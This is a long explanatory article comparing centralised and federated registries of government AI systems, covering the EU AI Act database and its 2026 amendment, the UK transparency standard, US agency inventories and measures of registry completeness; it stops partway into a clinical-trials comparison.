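# Centralised and federated registries for tracking deployed AI systems

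## What an AI registry is and how centralised and federated designs differ

An AI registry is a maintained list of AI systems, models or uses in which every entry has the same fields. A tax office's entry for its website chatbot, for example, might give the chatbot's purpose, its supplier, the official responsible and whether it is in service yet. Governments keep registries so that overseers (regulators, auditors, parliaments, courts, journalists, watchdog groups) can find out where AI is used and who is responsible for it. British and Dutch officials call them registers, American agencies call them inventories, and Chinese regulators use the term *beian*, which means filing. Some governments gather every entry in one database, while others leave entries with ministries, councils or companies, with or without a shared index to join them.

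Suppose a security researcher discovers that a popular language model leaks documents its users have pasted in. A regulator wants to know immediately which public bodies use the model. To find out from a registry, the regulator needs an entry for each use. Each entry must name the underlying model, even if the public body bought it as part of another firm's product. The entry must also be up to date, and it should identify a person who can switch the system off. The regulator also needs the right to read the entries and a way to search them.

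American federal agencies went through much the same exercise in early 2026, though for a political reason. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026), the Trump administration ordered every agency on 27 February to stop using technology from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after a dispute with the Pentagon. Journalists immediately turned to the inventories that agencies publish of their AI uses. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), published the same day, cited one pilot at the Office of Personnel Management from that agency's inventory. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half of the 20 agency inventories it covered.

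FedScoop called that "almost certainly an undercount". The inventories leave out the Department of Defense, national security uses and most research. Some agencies did not name the model they used. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although roughly 100 Treasury engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. Other agencies may have listed only the cloud company that gave them access to the model. A court paused the order on 26 March, according to the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing (GSA, 2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget published its combined inventory of 56 agencies on 14 April (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026), 46 days after the order.

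### Uses, systems, models and agents

A registry can list uses, systems or models, and one entry in those inventories shows the difference. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a tool that its cybersecurity operations centre uses to review possible incidents. The tool comes from Andesite AI, which accesses Claude Sonnet through Amazon's cloud. The use is reviewing incidents at the centre, the system is Andesite's tool, and the model is Claude Sonnet. Another agency could buy the same system for a different job, and many systems may run on the same model.

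A registry of uses will therefore tend to have the most entries, and overseers can learn the most from it about the people AI affects. A registry of systems has one entry per product, which suits a regulator who examines products before they go on sale. A registry of models needs far fewer entries and companies. It can hold details of training and safety testing, but overseers cannot tell from it where a model has been deployed. Entries for agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, need different fields: the accounts and tools each agent can access, what it has permission to do, and on whose behalf it acts.

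The regulator with the leaking model has to trace the model to the systems that run on it, and those systems to their uses. Separate registries can support this search only if their entries link to one another. The EU AI Act provides for the link from systems to uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, developers register high-risk systems, and a public body that uses one then selects it and registers its own use. The Commission has a test version of the database with invented entries. Its *High-risk AI systems* page lists an identifier and a developer for each system, and its *Deployments* page shows a fictitious product, VisionAI 3000, in use at the police department of The Hague, the municipality of Vienna and several other bodies.

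Existing registries mix these units. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compiles 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Some records describe systems, others describe uses or applications, and the same system can appear in several sources. Das and Guha therefore do not treat the number of records as a measure of how much AI a government has. The same caution applies to most headline totals, including those announced by governments.

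Registries also differ in who can read them. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, define algorithm registers as publicly accessible databases. That definition would exclude most of what Chinese regulators collect, since companies file detailed technical material and the public sees only a short summary. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, use a wider definition that includes registries mainly for regulators. The wider definition is more helpful here because a regulator who has to act quickly may need the fields that a government keeps from the public. Many registries are only partly public. The European Commission's *Article 71* opens most of the EU database to everyone, but only the Commission and certain national authorities will see the entries for policing, migration, asylum and border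 control. Public access is still useful because outsiders can spot omissions, as FedScoop's reporters did at the Treasury.

### Three designs

In a centralised registry, one body runs one database, and everyone covered by the rules submits entries to it directly. In a federated registry, several bodies keep their own registries under shared rules, and an index or exchange connects them. In scattered disclosure, each organisation publishes on its own site and there is no shared index.

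With a centralised registry, the regulator looking for the leaking model runs one search. The result is only as good as the filings, so a public body that has filed nothing will not appear. With a federated registry, the regulator searches an index, which either holds copies of the local entries or passes the query on to the local registries. This works if every local registry has a field for the model and staff enter the same name in it. Otherwise, the regulator must search the local registries one at a time. The design is attractive because each entry stays close to the staff who run the system and are likely to notice when it changes. Under scattered disclosure, the regulator must first find the sites and then read statements in many different forms. If an organisation has no page, it may have no AI or may not have published anything.

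Estonia has a central repository of almost 170 AI uses at nearly 60 institutions, according to *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Japan's arrangement is closer to a federated one, because each ministry compiles its own list of AI systems and regularly reports it to the country's Digital Agency. Australia requires each agency to publish a statement about its overall use of AI, which on its own would amount to scattered disclosure. But according to the OECD, Australia also has a mandatory repository of AI uses, so one government can run two of these designs at once.

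Germany has several AI registries that developed without shared rules or coordination. Peljto and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 proposal by Lorenz for a national register, describe at least five federal and state initiatives that publish information about AI systems, one of which has since closed. The same application sometimes appears on more than one platform under different names or with conflicting descriptions, so an overseer who added the lists together would count it more than once.

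### Five choices behind the word "central"

These definitions turn on where entries go and who keeps them. People who call a registry "central" often mean more than that, and the word covers five separate choices: who sets the rules, who files, who stores the entries, who checks them and who may read them. A government can centralise any one of these and leave the rest alone. Three existing registries combine them differently:

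- In China, the national internet regulator sets the rules, companies file, and officials store and check the filings before a service may launch, while the public can read only summaries.
- In the UK, central government sets the template and runs one public website, departments write the records and vouch for them, and nobody outside the department has to review them.
- In the United States, agencies write and publish their own inventories in varying detail, the Office of Management and Budget combines them, and anyone may read the result.

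The Chinese and British registries are similar in where they hold their data. But a Chinese company that fails to register can lose the right to launch its service, while a British department that fails to register may deploy its tool anyway, as Pi and colleagues found. The Chinese authorities have the formal power to check submissions, though Pi and colleagues doubt whether they can in practice verify such detailed ones.

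Where records are stored may matter least to the regulator with the leaking model, though it tends to get the most attention in arguments about central and federated designs. If twenty local registries use the same fields and the same names for models, a search across all of them should return the same results as a search of one database. But a central database full of unchecked entries has whatever gaps the filers left. How entries are filed and checked deserves at least as much scrutiny as the database.

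### Completeness, field completion, currency and usefulness

Three measures are useful for comparing registry designs. Completeness is the share of systems that should be registered that actually are. Field completion is the share of an entry's required fields that the filer has filled in. Currency is how closely entries match the systems as they run today. Field completion is the easiest to measure, since anyone who can read the registry can count the blanks. Completeness is much harder because it requires finding systems that aren't in the registry, and judging currency requires inspecting the systems themselves.

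Field completion also depends on how much the form requires. A registry's schema is the list of fields in an entry, with their definitions, and Das and Guha distinguish fields that the schema lacks from fields that filers left blank. They compared national schemas against 23 common fields. The American schema covered 21 of them, and on average 54.9 per cent of those were filled in. Argentina's covered five, all of which were filled in for every record. Argentina's completion rate is far higher, but an average American entry probably has more than twice as many of the common fields filled in, since 54.9 per cent of 21 is between eleven and twelve. The American schema was also the only one with a field for how a person can appeal, so even Argentina's full entries lack that information.

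An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose the law requires public bodies to register ten systems on a form with eight fields: name, public body, purpose, status, supplier, underlying model, contact and date of last change. The bodies have registered nine of the ten, so completeness is 90 per cent. In all nine entries they have filled in every field except the underlying model, so field completion is 63 out of 72, or 87.5 per cent. Five of the nine entries still match the systems as they run, so currency is 56 per cent. The first two figures are high, but a regulator who needs to know which bodies use the leaking model cannot find out directly from the entries, because the underlying model field is blank in all of them.

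The figures can also move in opposite directions. If the tenth body registers its system but fills in only the name and the public body, completeness rises to 100 per cent and field completion falls to 81 per cent (65 fields out of 80). If the managers of the original nine entries instead deleted the model field from the form, field completion would rise to 100 per cent without giving overseers any new information.

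A fourth measure, usefulness, is therefore needed. It is whether a named overseer can answer a particular question from the registry in time to act. It has no single score, because it varies with the overseer and the question. A parliamentary committee that wants to know which bodies use AI to decide on benefits could get most of its answer from the same nine entries, and a month's delay might do no harm. The regulator could write to the nine contacts and ask about the model, though some will have changed jobs. If the replies take a fortnight, they will arrive soon enough for a yearly review but much too late for the regulator to respond to a leak.

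### How registries spread

Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish algorithm registers, in September 2020, according to Peljto and colleagues. US federal agencies also compile inventories of their AI uses, and the 2025 edition lists 3,611. The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common template for public bodies, in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. China proposed its filing system for algorithms in 2021, made filing mandatory for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and then extended it to generative AI. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. The EU AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk systems, but most of its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*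 (2026). By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide.

Most governments that use AI still have no such list, even for their own staff. Das and Guha cite the OECD's survey, in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three countries reported a mandatory repository of AI uses, another ten had repositories to which agencies could contribute voluntarily, and the other 23 had neither. The OECD lists the three as Australia, Canada and Estonia, and its data run from January 2023 to December 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part, so the count leaves out the largest national inventory in Das and Guha's collection.

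The UK is not among the three countries with mandatory repositories, although its standard became mandatory for central government during the survey period. It is presumably among the ten with optional ones, because the OECD lists it as having an open register and reports that every country with an open register also has a central repository. The survey may have concerned a different list from the public one. In any case, Pi and colleagues report that a UK department faces no formal consequence for leaving a tool out, which blurs the boundary between mandatory and optional.

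## Deciding which systems must be registered

Nobody can tell whether a department has left a tool out of a registry unless the rules define what counts as one entry and which systems need one. These definitions also affect how much work it takes to fill in the registry and which overseers will find it useful.

### The unit of registration

Suppose a supplier builds a benefits chatbot on another company's language model and sells it to 40 councils. All 40 use it to answer claimants' questions. Twelve also use it to check claim forms for missing documents, which the supplier designed it to do as well. Three councils have altered their copies. One added its own opening hours, another connected the chatbot to payment records so that claimants can ask about their own case, and another reworked it to recommend whether officials should approve a claim. The number of entries depends on the unit:

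| Unit | Entries | A question the entries could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | An AI safety regulator: who built the model, and how did they test it? |
| Product | 1 to 4 | A product regulator: which company has to fix a fault in the chatbot? |
| Deployment (one organisation running the product) | 40 | A data protection authority: which councils do we contact about a leak? |
| Use (one job the product does for one organisation) | 53 | A benefits ombudsman: where does the chatbot influence who gets paid? |

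All 40 councils use the chatbot to answer questions, 12 also use it to check forms, and one also uses it to recommend decisions, making 53 uses in total. The ombudsman cares most about the use for recommending decisions, and only the registry of uses has a separate entry for it. In a registry of deployments, that council's entry would look much like the other 39, especially if the supplier wrote the description of the chatbot's purpose.

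Filing 53 forms for one chatbot is a lot of paperwork, but links between entries reduce it. The supplier can describe the product once, and each council then adds only what is specific to its own use.

The number of products is uncertain because someone has to decide when an altered copy becomes a new product. The EU AI Act's test for this is called substantial modification. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a change meets the test if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. New opening hours would not count as a substantial modification, but recommending decisions on claims would. The link to payment records might count, depending on what the supplier had planned for. The chatbot would therefore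 be two or three products under this test.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a council that turns an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, including registration. It may need the supplier's help to fill in the entry. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the supplier to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the council must fill in the entry without any right to the supplier's help.

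### Where to set the threshold

One option is to register every system that meets a definition of AI. Under the AI Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers more than machine learning. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act includes expert systems, which reason from rules and facts that human specialists have written down. Yet the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of what is not AI. Peljto and colleagues note that, in the same guidelines, the Commission concedes that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list.

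Simple scoring formulas are the main systems the definition excludes. A council might give a benefit claim three points for a recent change of address and five for irregular earnings, and investigate every claim that reaches eight. A clerk could do the sum by hand, so the formula would probably fall outside the definition. If the council switched to a machine-learning model, it would have an AI system to register, even if the model picked out exactly the same people. Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana, whose 2025 survey of EU registers Peljto and colleagues cite, warn that a definition without rule-based automation would leave out fixed scoring and eligibility systems of this kind.

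Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm without machine learning. It averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayment of benefits where the result did not match the income they had reported. Hundreds of thousands of people received wrongful demands. A registry that dropped the word "AI" from its criteria to cover such systems would need another test in its place, because a registry of all rule-based software would have to include every spreadsheet with a formula.

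The EU adds a test of risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, the management of workers and policing, and systems for those uses are high-risk unless an exemption applies. When the Commission prepared the Act, the estimate was that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. The risk test keeps the database short but leaves out some systems that can hurt people. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the legislators' reasons for the 2026 amendment, discusses bias in systems outside the high-risk class and mentions tools that score applications for permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from public services.

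A threshold based on effects covers any system that influences decisions about people, whatever its technology. Peljto and colleagues quote a 2021 definition by Murad, who describes a register as a log of algorithmic decision-making systems with "some level of direct impact" on citizens. This threshold would include the points formula and the permit tool but not an AI spam filter. However, officials have to judge how much influence a score has, and they may sincerely believe they only glance at it. The threshold can also miss the chatbot. If it wrongly tells a claimant that she does not qualify, she may never apply, so no decision is made. The threshold therefore needs a companion rule for tools that deal directly with the public, like the one in the UK standard.

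For public bodies, the effects test with that addition seems the best of the three. It takes more effort to apply, but it covers the systems that ombudsmen and courts are most likely to hear about.

Any threshold can also keep awkward systems off the list. Cath and Jansen, in a 2022 study that Peljto and colleagues discuss, found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A reader could have mistaken either register for a fair picture of the city's algorithms, even though its scope excluded the most disputed kinds.

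### Letting organisations classify themselves

The organisation that applies the threshold is usually the one that would have to do the extra work. Under the AI Act, the developer decides whether a system in one of the Annex III areas qualifies for an exemption. One ground for exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, is that people use the system only for preparatory tasks. The supplier of the benefits chatbot might argue that checking forms for missing documents is a preparatory task.

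The supplier would have good reason to claim the exemption. A developer that accepts the high-risk label must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of its data and provide for human oversight. A developer that claims the exemption must only write down its reasoning and file a shorter entry. Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system, but not of an exempt one. If the supplier decides that its form checker is exempt, the 12 councils that use it for that job don't have to file anything, so the database may not show that they use it.

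A company can misuse the exemption without acting in bad faith, because it is hard to tell which systems are high-risk, and a company in doubt will tend to choose the answer that costs less. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so how often developers will misuse the exemption is unknown.

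Regulators have some ways to check a claimed exemption. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments, points out that authorities can ask for a developer's written reasons, overrule the exemption, and fine a developer that used it to get around the rules. Anyone who suspects an abuse can complain. But an authority can only ask about a system it knows exists, which is the best argument for making exempt systems register too.

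### The EU database step by step

The Act's word for the developer is "provider". It covers any organisation that builds a system, or has one built, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For the chatbot, that is the supplier rather than the company behind the language model. Article 49 sets out who files, Article 71 gives the Commission the job of running the database, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the contents of each entry. The filing works as follows:

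1. The developer of a high-risk system registers itself and the system before selling it or putting it into service. Its entry has 13 items, including contact details, the trade name, the purpose, a short description of the data and operating logic, the countries where the system is available and the instructions for use.
2. A developer that considers its Annex III system exempt also registers itself and the system, with seven items.
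3. A public body that wants to use a high-risk system registers itself and its use. It supplies contact details, a link to the developer's entry, a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, where the law requires a data protection assessment, a summary of that as well.
4. For policing, migration, asylum and border control, developers and public bodies file in the non-public section, with fewer items.
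5. Developers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure register with national authorities.

Draft instructions on the Commission's test site, also titled *Frequently Asked Questions*, cover the first steps. A company first proves its identity, with documents that vary by country, and then fills in one form for each system. Private companies that only use a high-risk system don't have to file anything. The database would therefore show that a city council sorts job applications with a particular product, but not that a supermarket does. It also excludes high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, unless the AI also falls under Annex III.

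None of the lists in Annex VIII has a separate field for the underlying model. A regulator tracing a leaking model would have to rely on developers having mentioned it in their descriptions. The omission matters more since the 2026 amendment, which made supervision depend partly on who built the model. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a developer has built on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others, including the benefits chatbot. An official reading an entry may be unable to tell whether the AI Office or a national authority is responsible.

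In the non-public section, the developer of a police system leaves out six of the 13 items, including the description of the data and operating logic, as the European Commission sets out in Article 49. Police forces and border agencies omit both assessment summaries. The few authorities with access can find out that a system exists, who makes it and who uses it, but they have to request documents to learn how it works or how it might affect fundamental rights.

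AI systems for critical infrastructure go in national registries. The Commission's draft instructions give the examples of AI safety components in road traffic, in digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Articles 49 and 71 don't list the fields these registries must contain or provide for an index to join them. If a company sells the same control system to water utilities in ten countries, ten authorities may hold entries that nobody can search together. The EU's supposedly central design therefore mixes central and national filing, and the national part lacks the shared rules that would make it a federated registry.

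### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for the Annex III areas were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standards appeared only that October.

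The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register, Article 49, is in the fifth. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026. The Commission had read such gaps differently in December 2025, while the amendment was still a proposal. It argued to national governments that no system counts as high-risk until the section defining high-risk systems applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. The Commission's reading is more convincing, because Article 49 depends on the same definition throughout.

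Companies would in any case have had nowhere to register their systems. Henning reported in July 2026 that the official database would not open until the second half of 2027. A page on the Commission's test site, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes "the official database" as already established, but it is labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept.

The sharpest argument over registration was about exempt systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that their developers should no longer have to register them and should only keep a written self-assessment. When governments asked whether it had considered ways to reduce paperwork without losing track of these systems, the Commission replied that dropping the duty was proportionate and that strong safeguards remained. It added in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) that developers could then no longer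 get into trouble for failing to register. Industry mostly welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole.

Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register exempt systems, Pinsent Masons reported at the time of their deal. In the recitals, they called registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they cut two of the nine items in the registry entry. According to Osborne Clarke, they removed the short summary of why the developer considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of EU countries where the system is available.

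The entry still names the legal condition that the developer relies on. A journalist could see that the supplier of the form checker had claimed the exemption for preparatory tasks, but not why it thought it qualified. National authorities can still demand the full assessment, but they can no longer pick out the exempt systems on sale in their own country, so it is harder to know whose assessment to demand. The change saves the developer very little work, because the summary was a short version of a document it has to write anyway. Exempt systems in policing and migration have even shorter entries, without the legal condition. Article 49 still requires the list of countries in those entries, although the amendment deleted that item from Annex VIII.

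The amendment also leaves many older systems outside the database. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. The recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same model, as long as one copy was lawfully on the market before then. A supplier could sell recruitment software to a single firm in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged product to other private firms for years without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

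Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Tech Policy Press) that the delay rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. Even if companies don't rush, a search of the database in its first years will turn up little about software that was already in use when it opened.

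### Registering systems before launch

EU rules require a developer to register a system before launch, but Article 49 sets no minimum period between the two. An entry that appears the evening before launch would comply. By then a public body may well have signed the contract and trained its staff, so an objection would come too late to change much.

Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana want public bodies to register systems before deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership recommended the same in a joint report in 2021. They argue that citizens cannot take part in early decisions about a system they have never heard of. If the council that reworked the benefits chatbot had registered its plan, local welfare advisers could have asked it to test the recommendations on old claims before the launch, when this would have cost the council far less than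 it would afterwards.

Lorenz's proposal for a German national register would admit only systems that are or have been in operation. She wanted the list to be relevant to the public, and she had seen that only a quarter of the systems listed on one German platform were running. Peljto and colleagues found that this share had risen to two-thirds by May 2026, but counting every entry would still overstate how much AI the government was using. Officials may also be reluctant to publish plans that they could drop a month later.

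Much of this conflict goes away if each entry has a reliable status field. Under a standard that nine European cities developed through the Eurocities network, a system can be listed at any of seven stages, from planned to retired. A reader who filters for systems in operation gets roughly the list that Lorenz wants, while a welfare adviser can look at the plans. The Dutch register allows public bodies to enter systems before deployment but does not oblige them to, so a system missing from it may still be planned. The EU database's status field has no option for planned systems. A developer can only mark a system as on the market or in service, no longer on the market or in service, or recalled.

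A status field becomes inaccurate if nobody updates it when a project is cancelled. A registry could let entries for planned systems expire after a year unless the public body renews them. It could also require early registration only for systems that will affect decisions about people. Overseers would then get early notice of the systems they are most likely to question, and officials would not have to register every experiment with a transcription tool.

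The EU already requires early entries from developers who test high-risk systems in real-world conditions. They must register each test with an identification number, a summary of the plan and a note if the test stops early. Only the European Commission and market surveillance authorities can read these entries, unless the developer agrees to make them public.

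## Getting organisations to file

Once the rules define which systems need an entry, someone in each organisation has to find those systems and describe them. Overseers benefit from a full registry, but the officials who fill in the forms get little in return for the extra work and may face questions from journalists. A government can ask for entries, order them as a matter of policy, or require them by law and fine those who don't comply. It can also hold back a system's launch or budget until the entry exists (a gate), collect signed statements from bodies with nothing to register (nil returns), or have a central team compile entries from existing records.

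### Voluntary filing

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary for its first two years. According to the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), most teams write a record in three to five hours once they have the information. Gathering the information probably takes longer, because it has to come from the staff who run the tool, the data scientists, and often a supplier who worries about giving away intellectual property. Data ethics, legal and communications teams and senior managers may all need to clear the text. A record may also attract press attention, according to the guidance. Under a voluntary scheme, an official can avoid all of this by not filing, and faces no penalty for doing so.

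Few organisations filed. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That leaves about six from the standard's first two and a half years.

Police forces are still outside the mandate, and their filing history is similar. They had submitted two entries by the time of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands. Yet every chief constable had signed a covenant on using AI. Signing a general promise takes far less work than filing a record, which takes hours for each tool and invites questions about it.

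Some organisations file voluntarily. Computer Weekly reported that 10 of the 33 records in early 2025 came from local authorities under no obligation to file, and that all 10 appeared on 28 January. The shared date suggests that somebody coordinated them. Volunteers don't always choose their least controversial tools. Camden Council, for example, published a record of RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind with their rent. But readers of a voluntary registry cannot tell what a council chose to leave out.

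### The British mandate

The British government made the standard mandatory for central government on 6 February 2024, but took more than ten months to publish the detailed rules, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). For most of the first year, departments had to file without final rules on which tools the standard covered.

The policy covers all government departments, and arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. They must file a record for any tool, in pilot or in full use, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. The same software may therefore need a record for one use but not another. A program that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads application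 forms, because it may misread some people's writing and harm their chances, but not if it digitises an archive. A chatbot for the public is in scope, but one that helps staff with IT problems is not, and neither is a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting.

If the 40 councils with the benefits chatbot were in England, none of them would have to file. The mandate does not cover English local government, according to Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own policies. Scotland's duty is wider. According to the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, public bodies must record in its AI Register all AI use that is not centrally delivered, including systems still in development.

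The British policy models its exemptions on freedom of information law. The official imagines receiving a request to release a complete record of the tool. If the department would release all of it, it publishes the full record. If it would black out some passages, it publishes the record without them, preferably with a reason in each blank field. It publishes nothing only if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, which the policy describes as rare. The policy also discourages departments from applying the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly, on the grounds that companies selling to government should expect this much disclosure.

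The test is easy to apply because departments already have staff who handle freedom of information requests. Its weakness is that the request is hypothetical, so when a department quietly decides not to publish a record, there is no applicant to complain to the Information Commissioner, as there would be if a real request were refused.

The rollout began in March 2024 and had two phases. The first covered 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, and the second covered the remaining departments and the arm's-length bodies. Each department names one contact, who identifies the tools it uses, works out which are in scope and makes sure someone writes the records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that teams who agree in a meeting do not necessarily submit records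 straight away. Her team therefore drew up a plan to approach departments in stages and worked with their chief data officers.

| Date | Published records | Stage of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 | Two months after the rollout began |
| January 2025 | 33 | A month after the detailed rules appeared |
| May 2025 | 59 | Departments mapping tools and writing records |
| April 2026 | 125 | Four months after the departments' deadline |
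| 23 November 2026 | 157 | Almost eleven months after the deadline |

Ten of the 33 records counted in January 2025 were voluntary ones from local authorities, so at most 23 came from bodies that the mandate covered, almost a year after ministers announced it. The Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who examine government spending, called progress slow in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the standard, to report within six months on other departments' compliance. It also doubted that the department had enough leverage to drive change across the public sector.

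The government then gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. They met the deadline, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. This is the closest thing the UK has to a measure of completeness, because officials listed the tools first and then checked the records against that list. But departments compiled the list themselves, and it left out arm's-length bodies and any tool launched after March 2025. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* nevertheless describes the result as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

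Ministers have been more cautious. When an MP asked about a register of AI systems across government, the minister Ian Murray pointed to the standard's public repository in his answer of 13 February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Eleven days later, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, he conceded that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation.

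Filing has also slowed. The repository grew by about eight records a month between late January and early May 2025, by six a month over the following eleven months, and by four to five a month from April to November 2026. Departments may have nearly cleared their backlog, or the pressure to file may have eased once the deadline passed. Murray said in February that departments were deploying a growing number of AI tools, which makes the first explanation slightly less likely, though many of those tools may be internal and need no record.

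### The American inventories

An executive order of December 2020 required American federal agencies to compile and publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Early compliance was poor. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford could not find inventories for roughly half or more of the agencies. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 23 large agencies. Twenty had reported a total of about 1,200 uses of AI, but only five of those agencies had supplied full information for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and some included tools that turned out not to be AI.

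By then Congress had written the duty into law, though without a fine for agencies that ignore it. The current rules come from a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Each agency must update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and publish whatever it can. It must also mark the uses that are "high-impact", meaning that people's rights or safety depend heavily on what the AI produces. For those uses the agency must follow minimum safeguards or stop using the system. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards is therefore tempted not to mark a use as high-impact, just as a European developer may be tempted not to classify its own product as high-risk.

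The 2024 inventory had just over 1,700 entries from 37 agencies at first release. The 2025 edition has 3,611, and the budget office's combined version covers 56 agencies. Newly included agencies account for only part of the growth, because the average number of entries per agency also rose, from under 50 to about 64. Agencies may be using more AI or listing more of what they already had, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Either way, the gaps FedScoop described are large, including the absence of the Department of Defense and entries that don't name the model.

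There are 3,611 American entries and 157 British ones, but these counts are a poor measure of diligence because the American inventories include internal tools, most of which the British standard leaves out. The difference in timetables is more useful. All American agencies report on a common yearly cycle, so a journalist can see which of them have missed it. British departments file one tool at a time, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a department is late. The end-of-2025 deadline was an exception, and the departments met it.

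### Money in exchange for a record

In February 2025, new British guidance on digital spending required departments to comply with the algorithmic transparency standard, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). Murray told MPs a year later that before a team receives money for an in-scope tool, it must commit to publishing a record.

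The instructions to departments are less strict than that. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), only teams whose spending request has a high risk rating, or a rating that calls for central control, have to explain how they will comply. A team that answers "no" must give its reasons, but its request is not automatically rejected. A team can therefore get its money by promising to publish or by explaining why it won't. Neither Murray nor the guidance mentions a later check on whether the team kept its promise.

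A spending gate also misses any tool that needs no new money. Suppose a department's case-management software gains a feature that ranks applications by urgency, and the supplier switches it on in a routine update. The feature would probably be in scope, but no one submits a spending request for it. A team that writes its own scoring program during a quiet month doesn't submit one either.

The Treasury could easily make the gate stricter by holding back the last instalment of a project's funding until the record is online. Someone would then need to read the record, since a hurried team can pass a simple check with two vague paragraphs. Legal review of the wording would sometimes delay projects, and a minister who badly wanted a tool would press for an exception.

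### Clinical trials: a gate and a fine

Medicine offers better evidence about gates, because researchers have measured the effect of one. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US National Library of Medicine's public registry, opened in 2000. A 1997 law already required companies and researchers to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, but it set no penalty, and many did not comply.

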